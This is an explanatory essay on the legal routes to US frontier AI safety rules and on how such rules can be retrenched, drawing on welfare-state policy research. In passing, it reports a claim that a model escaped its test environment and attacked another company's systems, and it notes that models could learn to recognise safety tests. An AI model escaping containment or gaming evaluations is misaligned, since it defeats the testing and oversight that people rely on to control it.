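# Amending Old Laws or Writing New AI Statutes: Legal Routes to AI Safety Rules and the Risk of Retrenchment

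## Three legal routes to AI safety rules

AI safety rules are legal requirements meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm through accident, misuse, theft or a loss of human control. Most of the current debate concerns frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

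A government can make AI safety rules in three ways. Its agencies can apply existing statutes, which are laws passed by a legislature rather than rules or orders from the executive branch. Its legislature can also amend those statutes or write a new one about AI. American officials and legislators have tried all three since 2023. The European Union put most of its effort into one large new statute, the AI Act of 2024.

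As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general safety statute for frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The federal executive branch has used older statutes, presidential orders and voluntary agreements.

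### What the rules try to secure

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave an early and influential case for special rules on frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can appear without anyone expecting them. Developers struggle to prevent misuse once the public has a model, and models spread quickly, so a safeguard on one copy does little once another copy is loose. They concluded that regulators need safety standards, a view into how companies develop models, and some means of compelling compliance, possibly including licences. Proposals since then have mostly pursued some mix of six aims:

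- Reports to government. Developers tell an agency about their training runs, their test results and any serious incidents.
- Testing before release. Someone checks a model for dangerous capabilities before the public gets it. The federal bills now in play disagree about who. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, a House bill, government evaluators would work inside the companies, while two rival bills leave the testing to independent organisations, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
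- Power to stop a release. The SAFE AI draft would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. Under the Senate's MONITOR Act, no developer could release an advanced model without prior approval, which amounts to a licence.
- Security of model weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.
- Protection for whistleblowers. Anderljung and colleagues group this with disclosure duties, since staff can tell a regulator things that their employer would leave out.
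- Liability. People whom an AI system harms can recover damages from its developer. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covered one House draft that would make such suits easier to bring.

These aims require very different amounts of legal power. Many agencies can already demand information from companies, but very few can forbid a company to publish software. An old statute may therefore work well for requiring reports but give no power to stop a release.

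### From a statute to a rule

A bill becomes a federal statute when the House and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Committees screen bills first, and in the Senate it usually takes 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Most bills fail at one of these stages.

Congress rarely settles every detail itself. It often writes a delegation, the part of a statute that gives an agency power to make decisions or rules. Two pending bills differ in whether they delegate a definition. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or basic arithmetic steps, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) contains no such number. It would give a Commerce Department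 official 180 days to publish a definition, which the official could update afterwards. A delegated definition can keep up with the technology, but it can also change with the department's leadership.

An agency can use its delegated power through rules, guidance, orders or lawsuits. A rule binds everyone it covers, much as a statute does. To make one, the agency usually has to publish a proposal, take public comments and then issue the final text, a process called notice and comment. Guidance explains how the agency reads the law or plans to enforce it. It is quick to write but binds nobody outside the agency. An order binds a named party. Examples are licence decisions and the "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs an export licence. In a lawsuit, the agency asks a court to penalise conduct that a statute already forbids.

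An executive order ranks above these forms and below statutes. The president uses it to instruct agencies how to use the powers they already have. Apart from the few powers the Constitution gives the president directly, an executive order cannot create new authority over private companies, so anyone who receives an agency's demand can ask which statute supports it. Since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges decide that question themselves and no longer defer to the agency's reading.

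### The three routes and their edges

Applying an existing statute means that the executive branch uses a delegation already in force to reach AI, and no legislature votes on anything.

A legislature amends a statute by passing a new law that changes a few words of the old one or adds a section to it. The AI rule then uses the old statute's definitions, agency or penalties. In a small example from California, Assembly Bill 1008 amended the state's Consumer Privacy Act to clarify that it protects personal information in the output of AI systems (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). The amendment did not require a new enforcement system.

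Writing a new statute means passing a free-standing act with its own definitions, duties and enforcement provisions, as the three states with frontier AI laws did.

Nearly every case can be classified by asking whether a legislature voted and, if it did, whether the new text relies on the old statute for anything it needs to work. The second question matters because lawmakers can put almost anything inside an old act. A section with its own regulator, duties and penalties would effectively be a new statute, even inside an old act.

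The AI Security and Innovation Act is narrowly an amendment rather than a new statute. It would add a section 5304 to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. That section would have its own director, duties, budget and end date, but it would take basic terms such as "artificial intelligence system" from the 2020 act, whose definitions the bill expands.

Most of what the same bill would create already exists. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed under the Trump administration, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. The executive branch set up the office on its own, and the bill would write it into statute. This amendment would secure the office but impose no safety rules or other new duties on developers. Testing agreements would stay voluntary,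 the director would have no regulatory or enforcement power, and no government could use what a developer shares to regulate that developer's related activity.

The bill would affect the office itself. An administration can reorganise a unit that it created, but it needs Congress to abolish one that a statute requires. That protection would be temporary, because the section would expire after five years. The bill authorises money through fiscal 2032, so if Congress had passed it in 2026, the office's statutory basis would have expired some months before its funding authorisation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), probably partly because the bill is mild.

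Executive orders cause the most confusion, because two orders that look alike can have completely different legal force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require developers of powerful models to report on their training, their protection of model weights, and their red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This requirement was an application of an existing statute, because its legal force came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), traces the power to section 705 of that act.

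President Trump's Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published in June 2026 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by citing only the Constitution and the laws in general as its authority. Its section on frontier models directs officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Another clause states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing. Because the framework is voluntary, that part of the order uses none of the three routes. Elsewhere, though, the order relies on existing statutes by directing the Attorney General to prioritise prosecutions under identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud laws when offenders use AI to break into computers.

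The White House's accord with six AI companies also falls outside the three legal routes. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place a month later, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges overlap with several of the aims above, but they are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

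### Rules on uses and rules on development

Rules on use govern what someone does with an AI system, such as screening job applicants, setting credit terms or impersonating a voter, while rules on development govern how a company trains, tests, secures and releases a model, before most users have used it.

Old statutes cover much of the first area because they usually forbid a result regardless of the tool used. Fraud is illegal whether or not a chatbot wrote the email. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are already illegal. Wang and Barocas (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that regulators were applying employment, credit and housing laws to predictive software years before ChatGPT. *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing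 Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, lists such powers across the federal government.

Existing laws mostly do not cover AI development. LawAI concluded in a 2024 memo that existing authorities could not support a full system for tracking and licensing the creation and spread of frontier models. The authorities it ranked highest, the Defense Production Act and export controls, would each cover only part of such a system. Export rules can require a licence to send controlled technology abroad, but they generally exempt anything a company publishes openly, so a developer that posts its weights for all to download mostly escapes them. The Defense Production Act also lets the president allocate scarce goods, so officials could in theory reserve advanced chips for developers that meet safety conditions. But no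 president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and LawAI thought such a use unlikely.

Wang and Barocas doubt that this gap needs filling, arguing that general-purpose models make poor regulatory targets. The same model can write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, and each use carries its own risks. A rule that covers every use has to rely on technical features such as size or computing power, and ends up broad but shallow. Wang and Barocas would instead regulate applications and their effects.

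The argument is persuasive for discrimination or bad legal advice, but much weaker for harms that can occur without a customer. A rule on applications would not cover thieves copying a model's weights, or a model breaking out of its test environment and attacking another company's systems. Representative Jacobs says such an attack has happened in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

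Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that frontier development needs its own rules but share the worry about technical thresholds. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies, based on something like their yearly spending on AI research. The FRONTIER Act now combines the two approaches by keeping the 10²⁶ threshold and adding higher tiers that depend on spending.

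### Why the choice of route matters

The government can act faster under existing statutes than under new ones. Commerce was demanding reports under Executive Order 14110 by late January 2024, three months after Biden signed it. The SAFE AI draft would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028.

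A new statute can reach furthest, because Congress can write duties to fit frontier developers, within constitutional limits. An agency using existing law can go only as far as an earlier Congress allowed, and that Congress usually had another industry in mind. An amendment falls between the two, and its reach depends a lot on which act it amends.

An agency that stretches an old statute to cover AI may lose in court because a judge finds that the statute never gave it the power. Critics of Order 14110 argued that the Defense Production Act concerns production, not restriction. LawAI found that argument weak, but conceded that indefinite reporting departed from the one-off industry surveys for which Commerce had mostly used section 705. Amendments and new statutes largely avoid this problem because the legislature itself grants the power, but they can still be unconstitutional. Federal courts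 have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California on free-speech grounds, as Curl and Rozenshtein note, and a safety law that compels companies to publish information could face a similar challenge.

The routes also differ in how easily their rules can be undone. Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office, in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Undoing a final rule normally takes another round of notice and comment, and repealing a statute takes another act of Congress. A reasonable first guess is that executive orders are the least durable and statutes the most, though a statute can lose its force without any change to its text.

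## What retrenchment is and the forms it takes

Retrenchment is the deliberate weakening of an existing policy, by open repeal or by less visible means. The idea comes from research on public pensions, health care, housing aid and other welfare-state programmes. The political scientist Paul Pierson asked in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher mostly failed to shrink these programmes, though both wanted to.

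Pierson distinguished programmatic retrenchment, which cuts a programme directly, from systemic retrenchment, which makes later cuts more likely. Programmatic retrenchment includes both lower spending and redesigns that leave only a basic safety net. Systemic retrenchment may leave a programme untouched for years. For example, a government might lower taxes so that its successors cannot afford the programme, or weaken the unions and other groups that would defend it.

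Spending is a poor measure of retrenchment in AI safety rules, which cost the government little. The closest equivalent to a benefit cut is requiring less of developers, covering fewer of them, or making it less likely that anyone checks their compliance. Disbanding the only office with staff able to test models would be systemic retrenchment, because it would weaken every later rule that relied on testing.

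### Why cutting a policy differs from creating one

A politician who creates a pension can take credit for it, because recipients notice the benefit while the cost is spread thinly over taxpayers. Cutting the pension imposes a noticeable loss on recipients and saves each taxpayer little, and voters tend to react more strongly to a loss than to an equal gain. By then the programme has also gained defenders, an effect called policy feedback. The American Association of Retired People, for example, was founded in 1958 and had 28 million members by the late 1980s. Pierson concluded that politicians who cut programmes are mostly trying to avoid blame.

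Governments can compensate the people who lose from a cut, often by exempting everyone who already receives the benefit. They can also divide the losers by tightening eligibility for one group and sparing the rest. Pierson thought hiding the cut mattered most. A government can freeze a benefit while prices rise, so that no single year's loss looks large. It can cut payments to hospitals and let the hospitals raise their prices. It can leave the decision to local officials, or pass a cut that takes effect years later. Delay worked well in public housing. When Reagan and Thatcher cut construction, current tenants lost nothing, and nobody could organise the people who would have become tenants a decade later.

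Housing and unemployment insurance shrank substantially in both countries, and so did Britain's state pension. Overall, though, social spending stayed at roughly the same share of the economy.

Safety regulation reverses much of this pattern. A safety rule imposes a precisely known cost on a few developers and slightly lowers the risk of harm for everyone else. Repeal therefore brings large gains to a few companies and a small, uncertain loss to the public. By Pierson's reasoning, such a rule should be easier to cut than a pension, and Pierson found larger changes in regulatory policy than in the welfare state. The cut is probably easier to hide too. Jensen and colleagues, reassessing Pierson's book, say it portrays voters as self-serving, poorly informed and overly suspicious of change. Few voters will know what a rule on the security of model weights requires. A serious accident could change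 that quickly, so politicians who weaken a safety rule are partly relying on nothing going wrong while they are in office.

### The open ways of undoing a rule

How hard it is to undo a policy openly depends mostly on its legal form. The times below are rough.

| Method | Who must agree | Main steps | Usual time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revoke an executive order | The president | Sign a new order; agencies then unwind their own work under the old one | A day, plus the agencies' work |
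| Withdraw guidance | The agency's leaders | Publish a notice of withdrawal | Days |
| Settle or drop a pending case | The agency, usually the company, sometimes a judge | Negotiate and file the papers | Weeks to months |
| Reopen a finished case | The agency or court that issued the order | Request a change and give reasons; the agency or court decides | Months |
| Repeal a rule | The agency, usually after White House review | Propose, take comments, publish the final repeal, wait 30 days | Often a year or more, plus lawsuits |
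| Use the Congressional Review Act | Majorities in both houses and the president, or two thirds of each house over a veto | Introduce a resolution within the time limit, vote, sign | Weeks to months |
| Cut funds | Both houses and the president | Put a lower sum or a spending ban in a budget bill | Set by the yearly budget; a ban usually needs renewal |
| Repeal a statute | Both houses, usually with 60 senators, and the president | Pass a new statute | Months to years, if ever |
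| Win a court ruling | A judge, and higher courts on appeal | Someone whom the rule harms sues; the judge blocks it or strikes it down | Weeks for a temporary block, years for a final answer |

Revoking an executive order does not cancel the final rules that agencies wrote under it. Each rule still has to be repealed separately through notice and comment (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2025). The agency also has to justify the change in court. It must give good reasons, address any facts that supported the old rule and consider the people who relied on it (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021, *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*).

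Rules finished in a president's last weeks are easier to withdraw or delay. An agency can usually withdraw a final rule without taking comments if the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, has not yet published it. New presidents routinely order such withdrawals. President Trump's first-term memo also directed agencies to postpone by 60 days published rules that had not yet taken effect, and it covered guidance as well, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Once a rule is in force, though, courts usually treat a suspension as an amendment, which requires notice and comment.

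An administration that inherits a lawsuit against a rule it dislikes can also decline to defend the rule and let the challengers win, which may be quicker than repealing it.

### The Congressional Review Act

This 1996 statute gives Congress a faster way to cancel agency rules. Agencies must send each new rule to both houses, and members then have 60 days, not counting long adjournments, to introduce a resolution against it. According to the American Action Forum, the Senate can pass the resolution by simple majority for a limited period, without the usual 60 votes. Senator Cramer (2026) cites the statute's sponsors, who said that agency rules sometimes surprise Congress and the public, and that elected officials should be able to stop them.

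A rule that arrives late in a session gets a fresh review period in the next one. For 2026, that meant rules received from about 19 August 2025 onwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's note on this "lookback" period (2026). After an election, a new Congress and president can cancel several months of their predecessors' rules. The act achieves little unless the president agrees. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* counts 42 successful resolutions by December 2025, 38 of them signed by Trump. Presidents vetoed another 17.

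The act can restore a rule as well as remove one, because an agency's repeal of a rule is itself a rule that Congress can cancel. One of the three resolutions that Biden signed in June 2021 cancelled a Trump-era rule that had removed methane limits for oil and gas operations.

Guidance is more exposed to repeal than it looks. The act covers many documents that never went through notice and comment, and agencies often fail to send those to Congress, so the 60-day period never starts. Members have begun asking the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, whether an old document counts as a rule. If the office says it does, the period opens, even years later. In April 2026, both houses used this route when they voted to cancel a mining moratorium in Minnesota that was more than three years old, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional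 Review Act* (2026). An agency that issues guidance on AI can avoid this risk by sending it to Congress immediately.

A successful resolution also bars the agency from issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a law allowing it. A resolution is partly systemic retrenchment in Pierson's sense because the next administration may not be able to start again, as it could after an ordinary repeal.

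### Drift, conversion and layering

All of these procedures leave a public record. Political scientist Jacob Hacker's *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) argued that Pierson had focused too much on formal decisions, because American social programmes had survived on paper while protecting people against fewer of the risks they faced. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) extended the argument to institutions in general.

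**Drift** happens when a rule loses its effect because the world changes and the text does not. A minimum wage that isn't adjusted for inflation buys less every year. Hacker's main example is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, a 1974 federal law on workplace benefits. A little-noticed clause stopped states from regulating health plans that employers paid for directly. At the time, most employers bought coverage from insurers, whom the states could regulate. Companies then switched to paying directly, partly to escape state rules, and when states later tried to extend health coverage, they could not regulate those plans. To keep the exemption, employers only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, and they did.

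Drift can happen by accident, so it counts as retrenchment only when someone knowingly blocks an update to the law. A computing-power threshold that leaves capable small models unregulated is at first just out of date. It becomes retrenchment if companies or legislators work to prevent its revision.

**Conversion** happens when the people who apply a rule turn it to a new purpose without changing the rule itself. American tax law has long subsidised pensions and health insurance that employers choose to offer, and it gives employers wide freedom over what to offer and to whom. Over several decades, employers reduced cover for lower-paid workers and moved more risk onto employees. The subsidies were meant to spread risk, and they continued even as they did less to spread it.

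Conversion can also strengthen a policy. Mahoney and Thelen describe how Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964 to fight job discrimination but deliberately made it weak. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and generous court rulings turned the law into one of the world's strongest affirmative action regimes. Applying an old statute to AI is often this kind of conversion. But when an agency uses its discretion to extend a statute, its next leaders can use the same discretion to narrow it.

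**Layering** means adding new provisions that change how an old policy works without repealing it. Social Security, the American public pension, has detailed benefit formulas and millions of attentive recipients, so its opponents could not reinterpret it or easily cut it. When they had enough votes in the early 1980s, the late 1990s and the early 2000s, they created or expanded tax breaks for private retirement accounts. The public pension stayed in place but now competed with subsidised private accounts. Mahoney and Thelen report that European conservatives backed voluntary private pensions, hoping to slowly shift the balance away from public ones. A later act could similarly weaken an AI safety law by letting developers satisfy it by joining a voluntary scheme with lower standards.

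Hacker expects conversion when legislation is blocked but officials have room to reinterpret a policy. Mahoney and Thelen instead expect it when opponents have little power to block change, because people who can stop a new law can often stop a new interpretation too. Hacker's view seems to fit American agencies better, since a president can redirect an agency while Congress is deadlocked. But since *Loper Bright*, judges can block more of those reinterpretations.

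Béland and Powell relay a broader criticism that these terms often describe a change without explaining it. That seems right, and the terms are most useful here as a list of things to look for. They do suggest a trade-off, however, in which a precise statute is hard to convert but likely to drift, while a broad delegation is easier to convert but less likely to drift.

### Hard cases

If a legislature passes a safety law and then postpones its starting date by a year, the duties stay the same on paper, but developers spend a year without them, and several generations of models may come out in that time. This is temporary retrenchment, and it stops being temporary if the legislature keeps extending the delay. A waiting period in the original law, such as the 18 months in the draft SAFE AI Act, may be unwise, but it isn't retrenchment because it takes nothing away from an existing policy.

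Retrenchment is harder to identify when a narrower law replaces a flawed one. It helps to compare what each law would actually have made developers do. If the old law required a test that nobody knew how to run, dropping the test barely reduces safety. But if the new law also exempts most of the companies the old one covered, or removes the regulator's power to fine them, it is retrenchment despite the old law's flaws. Many replacements both fix flaws and weaken protections, and sponsors will tend to call the whole thing a repair, so each change needs checking separately.

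Retrenchment can happen while the law stays the same, as when new leaders tell a regulator to stop bringing cases, though the next leaders can reverse this. If the legislature never gave the regulator any staff and nobody ever brought a case, the policy was weak from the start and has not been retrenched. A lack of cases proves little by itself, since companies may be complying. Staff numbers, budgets, opened investigations and internal instructions are better evidence.

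### Correction, backlash and planned expiry

A correction changes a rule so that it serves its original purpose better. Raising a threshold that caught harmless models by mistake is a correction, even though fewer companies then have to comply. People will disagree about a rule's purpose, so distinguishing correction from retrenchment is partly a political judgement, but the record of what legislators said they wanted narrows the disagreement.

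Backlash is organised opposition, and it may achieve nothing. House Republicans voted more than fifty times in about four years to repeal or amend the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health law, but the law survived. Retrenchment can also happen with almost no backlash, as it did with the 1974 benefits clause.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so expiry is part of the original agreement. Congress set 6 September 2021 as the end of its extra pandemic unemployment benefits, so ending them then was not retrenchment. About half the states withdrew earlier, and they did cut an existing policy. Blocking the renewal of a law that is still needed is closer to drift, because opponents win by preventing a vote. The proposed five-year expiry for CAISI would give its critics a chance to do this.

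### When durability is a problem

Durability is how long a policy keeps its original force, regardless of whether the policy is good. The British Labour Party began in 1900 committed to abolishing the House of Lords, an unelected chamber then made up mostly of hereditary aristocrats. Mahoney and Thelen recount that Labour had several chances to abolish it but never did. Instead, governments of different parties reduced the chamber's powers and changed its membership step by step over the century. The 1974 benefits clause also lasted, which frustrated states that wanted to insure more people.

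Hacker thinks these problems have the same cause as the welfare state's resilience. The many vetoes in American lawmaking protect programmes from repeal, but they also stop Congress from updating them. The Congressional Review Act creates a similar problem, since its bar on similar rules can stop an agency from issuing a better version of a bad rule.

Designers also cannot reliably predict what effects a durable feature will have. Franklin Roosevelt funded Social Security through workers' contributions partly to stop populists from expanding it recklessly. Decades later, the same feature helped protect the program from conservatives who wanted to cut it.

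This uncertainty is worse for AI than for pensions because knowledge about the technology goes out of date quickly. A statute that permanently required one safety test could do harm once models learned to recognise the test, since developers could keep pointing to their passing scores. A better statute would probably make the basic duty to test and the power to enforce it hard to remove, but let an agency change the tests. Officials who want weaker tests could use this flexibility, but a legislature can reduce that risk by requiring them to publish their reasons and take comments before changing a test.

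## How laws build support or provoke their own undoing

Later politicians decide whether to keep a legal duty, however firmly a legislature wrote it into law. Their choice depends partly on whether the law has since given some people a reason to defend it and others a reason to attack it. This effect is called policy feedback, and E. E. Schattschneider summed it up in a 1935 book on tariffs with the line "new policies create a new politics". Most of the research on it dates from the 1980s onwards, and much of it is about why welfare programmes survive.

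*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) grouped the early work under two mechanisms. First, a policy gives people money, powers and incentives, which change what they can do in politics and what they stand to lose. Second, it changes what people know and believe about government. Both can affect officials, organised groups and ordinary voters.

### How a policy gains defenders

Groups often form after a policy is adopted. When Congress made pensions for Union veterans of the Civil War more generous, veterans organised to ask for more. Their largest organisation, the Grand Army of the Republic, gained members and set up a committee in Washington to lobby for pensions. Sweden let unions run its unemployment insurance funds, which gave workers a practical reason to join and helped make the unions powerful. The American Association of Retired Persons grew partly by selling its members health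 insurance that the government did not provide.

Policies also lead people to make commitments that are expensive to reverse. Social Security pays today's pensioners out of today's contributions, so a switch to private savings would make one generation pay for both its parents' pensions and its own. Pierson thinks this prevented Reagan from privatising it. Britain's earnings-related pension was less mature, because Labour and Conservative governments had kept changing course in the 1960s and 1970s, and Thatcher achieved a large shift to private provision. Something similar could happen with safety regulation. A company that has built a test laboratory and hired compliance staff gains less from repeal, and it may want new rivals to bear the same expense.

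Beliefs matter because voters respond to a policy only if they notice a result and can trace it to a decision by someone in government. The more steps between the decision and the result, the fewer people make the link. A manufacturer knows how much a tariff helps it, but shoppers rarely blame trade policy for high prices. Voters are unlikely to notice the benefits of safety rules or credit government for them, because the main benefit is that accidents don't happen.

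People can also learn to dislike a policy. The Civil War pensions built a strong lobby for themselves, but influential middle-class reformers saw them as a patronage scandal. The memory of that scandal turned reformers against similar programmes and held back federal social spending until the New Deal of the 1930s.

The best-known evidence that laws can build support among voters comes from Andrea Campbell's study of Social Security, *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003). As the programme grew, older Americans voted more, contacted officials more often and gave more to campaigns. Social Security raised their incomes, tied their well-being to decisions in Washington, and gave parties and interest groups an obvious bloc to court. When politicians proposed cuts to Social Security and Medicare in the 1980s and 1990s, older people, unlike other age groups, sent a surge of letters to elected officials,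 which helped defeat the cuts. Poorer pensioners, who depended most on the payments, were more likely than richer ones to take political action because of the programme.

A benefit alone doesn't produce this effect. Americans on cash welfare deal with caseworkers who have wide and often arbitrary power over their payments. They tend to vote less, apparently because they conclude that government does not listen to people like them. Much of this research compares recipients with other people, who may have differed from the start. Oregon allowed a fairer comparison in 2008, when it expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, in a nearly random way. The economists Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein found that the expansion raised turnout in that year's presidential election by 7%, but the effect soon faded.

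### When the support never appears

Pierson warned in 1993 that researchers had collected persuasive examples of feedback without learning how common it was. Later writers found many cases where it failed. Eric Patashnik and Julian Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, called the power of policies to change politics "contingent, conditional, and contested". A reform may help too few people, or help them too little, to change anyone's behavior. Its opponents may discredit it before it takes hold. Galvin and Thurston (2017), in *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, treat self-reinforcement as only one of many courses a policy might take.

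The Affordable Care Act did not reliably win over the people it helped. Millions used its popular provision letting young adults stay on their parents' health insurance until age 26, but the provision did not make young people more likely to vote, probably because their parents paid for private plans and the government's role was hard to see. Approval of the act rose in states that had expanded Medicaid, but only after the 2016 election made repeal a real threat. Jacobs and Mettler, in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, draw on the act to argue that policy feedback is far from universal and that other forces can offset it.

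Patashnik already made the broader point in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), a book about what happens to American reforms after Congress passes them. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that reforms last when they build a coalition with a stake in them, lead companies or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse, and divide their opponents. The health act did some of this badly. People could see its costs early, including the requirement to buy insurance and the cancellation of some existing plans, while several of its main benefits took three or four years to arrive.

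Congress never repealed the whole act, but it scrapped the penalty for going uninsured, a tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to control costs. The ban on charging sick people higher premiums survived. A statute can therefore last while losing the provisions that impose costs, and an AI safety law consists mostly of such provisions.

### How a policy makes enemies

Self-undermining feedback strengthens a policy's opponents or wears out its supporters. In *When Policies Undo Themselves*, Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver (2015) expect it to arise when organised groups suffer unforeseen losses, when politicians publicise the costs to exploit voters' dislike of losses, or when new alternatives emerge, so that dropping the policy no longer means going without one.

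Farmers, fuel makers and environmental groups all backed the EU's promotion of biofuels at first. The political scientist Grace Skogstad found that part of this coalition turned against the policy once people understood its unforeseen effects on land use and food prices, and that the EU reduced its support without ending it.

Regulation can also unite businesses that otherwise have little in common. American regulatory statutes of the early 1970s mostly applied across many industries. According to David Vogel, whose account Pierson uses, this made executives more aware of the interests they shared. They formed or revived organisations that represented business in general, including the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. An AI statute that covered every employer that uses a chatbot would risk the same reaction. A statute that covered only frontier developers probably would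 not, although those few companies have enough money to fight it on their own.

Patashnik argues in *Limiting Policy Backlash* that policies sometimes generate the backlash against them, and developed the subject further in *Countermobilization* (2023). Backlash requires people with a motive and the means to organise, and they get further when they have influential allies or when leaders disagree among themselves. Most backlashes combine real public anger with deliberate organising by elites.

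In the 1970s, the federal government required new cars to have a device that stopped the engine from starting until the driver buckled up. The device inconvenienced drivers on every trip, and nobody could identify the people whose lives it saved. Congress banned the requirement in 1974. An AI safety rule that made a popular chatbot visibly slower or more annoying could be undone for the same reason, but users would have no such reason to oppose a rule about how a company stores its model weights.

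Patashnik also counted *New York Times* articles on domestic policy that used the word "backlash" between 1960 and 2019, and found 1,932. The count was highest in 1964 (171) and 1966 (131), followed by 2017, 2016 and 2019. In the 1960s the articles were largely about civil rights, but by the 2010s they covered health care, trade, immigration and many other subjects. The totals are weak evidence about the amount of backlash because they partly reflect how much journalists like the word. The wider range of subjects is stronger evidence that backlash has spread to more areas of policy. Patashnik attributes this spread to polarised parties, cultural change and the growth of the federal government, which has given people more policies to react against.

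### How long programmes, laws and orders last

Case studies can explain why a policy survived, but they can't show how often policies survive. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed every federal domestic programme that began between 1971 and 2003, and distinguished programmes that ended from those that Congress restructured. According to Patashnik's summary in the Niskanen Center interview, a programme had a 4% to 5% chance of being restructured or terminated in each of its first ten years, and about a 1% chance of being terminated. If those odds held steady, between a third and two fifths of programmes would be restructured or terminated within a decade. About 15% had ended within 20 years.

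Congress was most likely to end, transform or cut a programme when its partisan make-up differed substantially from that of the Congress that had created it. The danger seems to ease with age, but not at first. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead found in *Congress in Reverse* that a law's chance of repeal rises for about ten years after the president signs it.

These figures apply only loosely to safety rules. Many federal programmes regularly need new money from Congress, and recipients notice when payments stop, whereas a regulation can stay in the code for decades while nobody enforces it. Regulations might therefore survive more often than spending programmes, but their survival would be weaker evidence that they still had any effect. Survival rates also don't show whether a programme won supporters over time or was popular from the start.

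Researchers appear to disagree about what kind of coalition produces a lasting law. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that Congress amended significant laws sooner when they came from divided government, or from a House and Senate that were far apart ideologically, than when a strong and unified coalition wrote them. Ragusa and Birkhead found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that passed with one party's votes than a law with support from both, regardless of the total number of votes.

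One finding concerns repeal, while Maltzman and Shipan counted amendments, which can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. Rivals who write a law together probably leave details for later Congresses to settle, while a law passed by one party gives the other a reason to repeal it. The repeal result may overstate how much bipartisan support protects a law, because the parties tend to cooperate on subjects that few people fight over, and those laws might have lasted anyway.

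Presidents can issue executive orders without building a coalition. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013 and found that an order's lifespan depended on its own features and on the changing political climate. A later extension of Thrower's data covers nearly 6,500 orders up to January 2021. Presidents had revoked only about 26% of the non-ceremonial ones.

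That makes orders look more durable than they are, because many stay on the books after they have served their purpose. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 at once, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's original data, and the White House described them as obsolete or inactive. In the extended data, an order had an average 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order was issued when one party held both Congress and the presidency.

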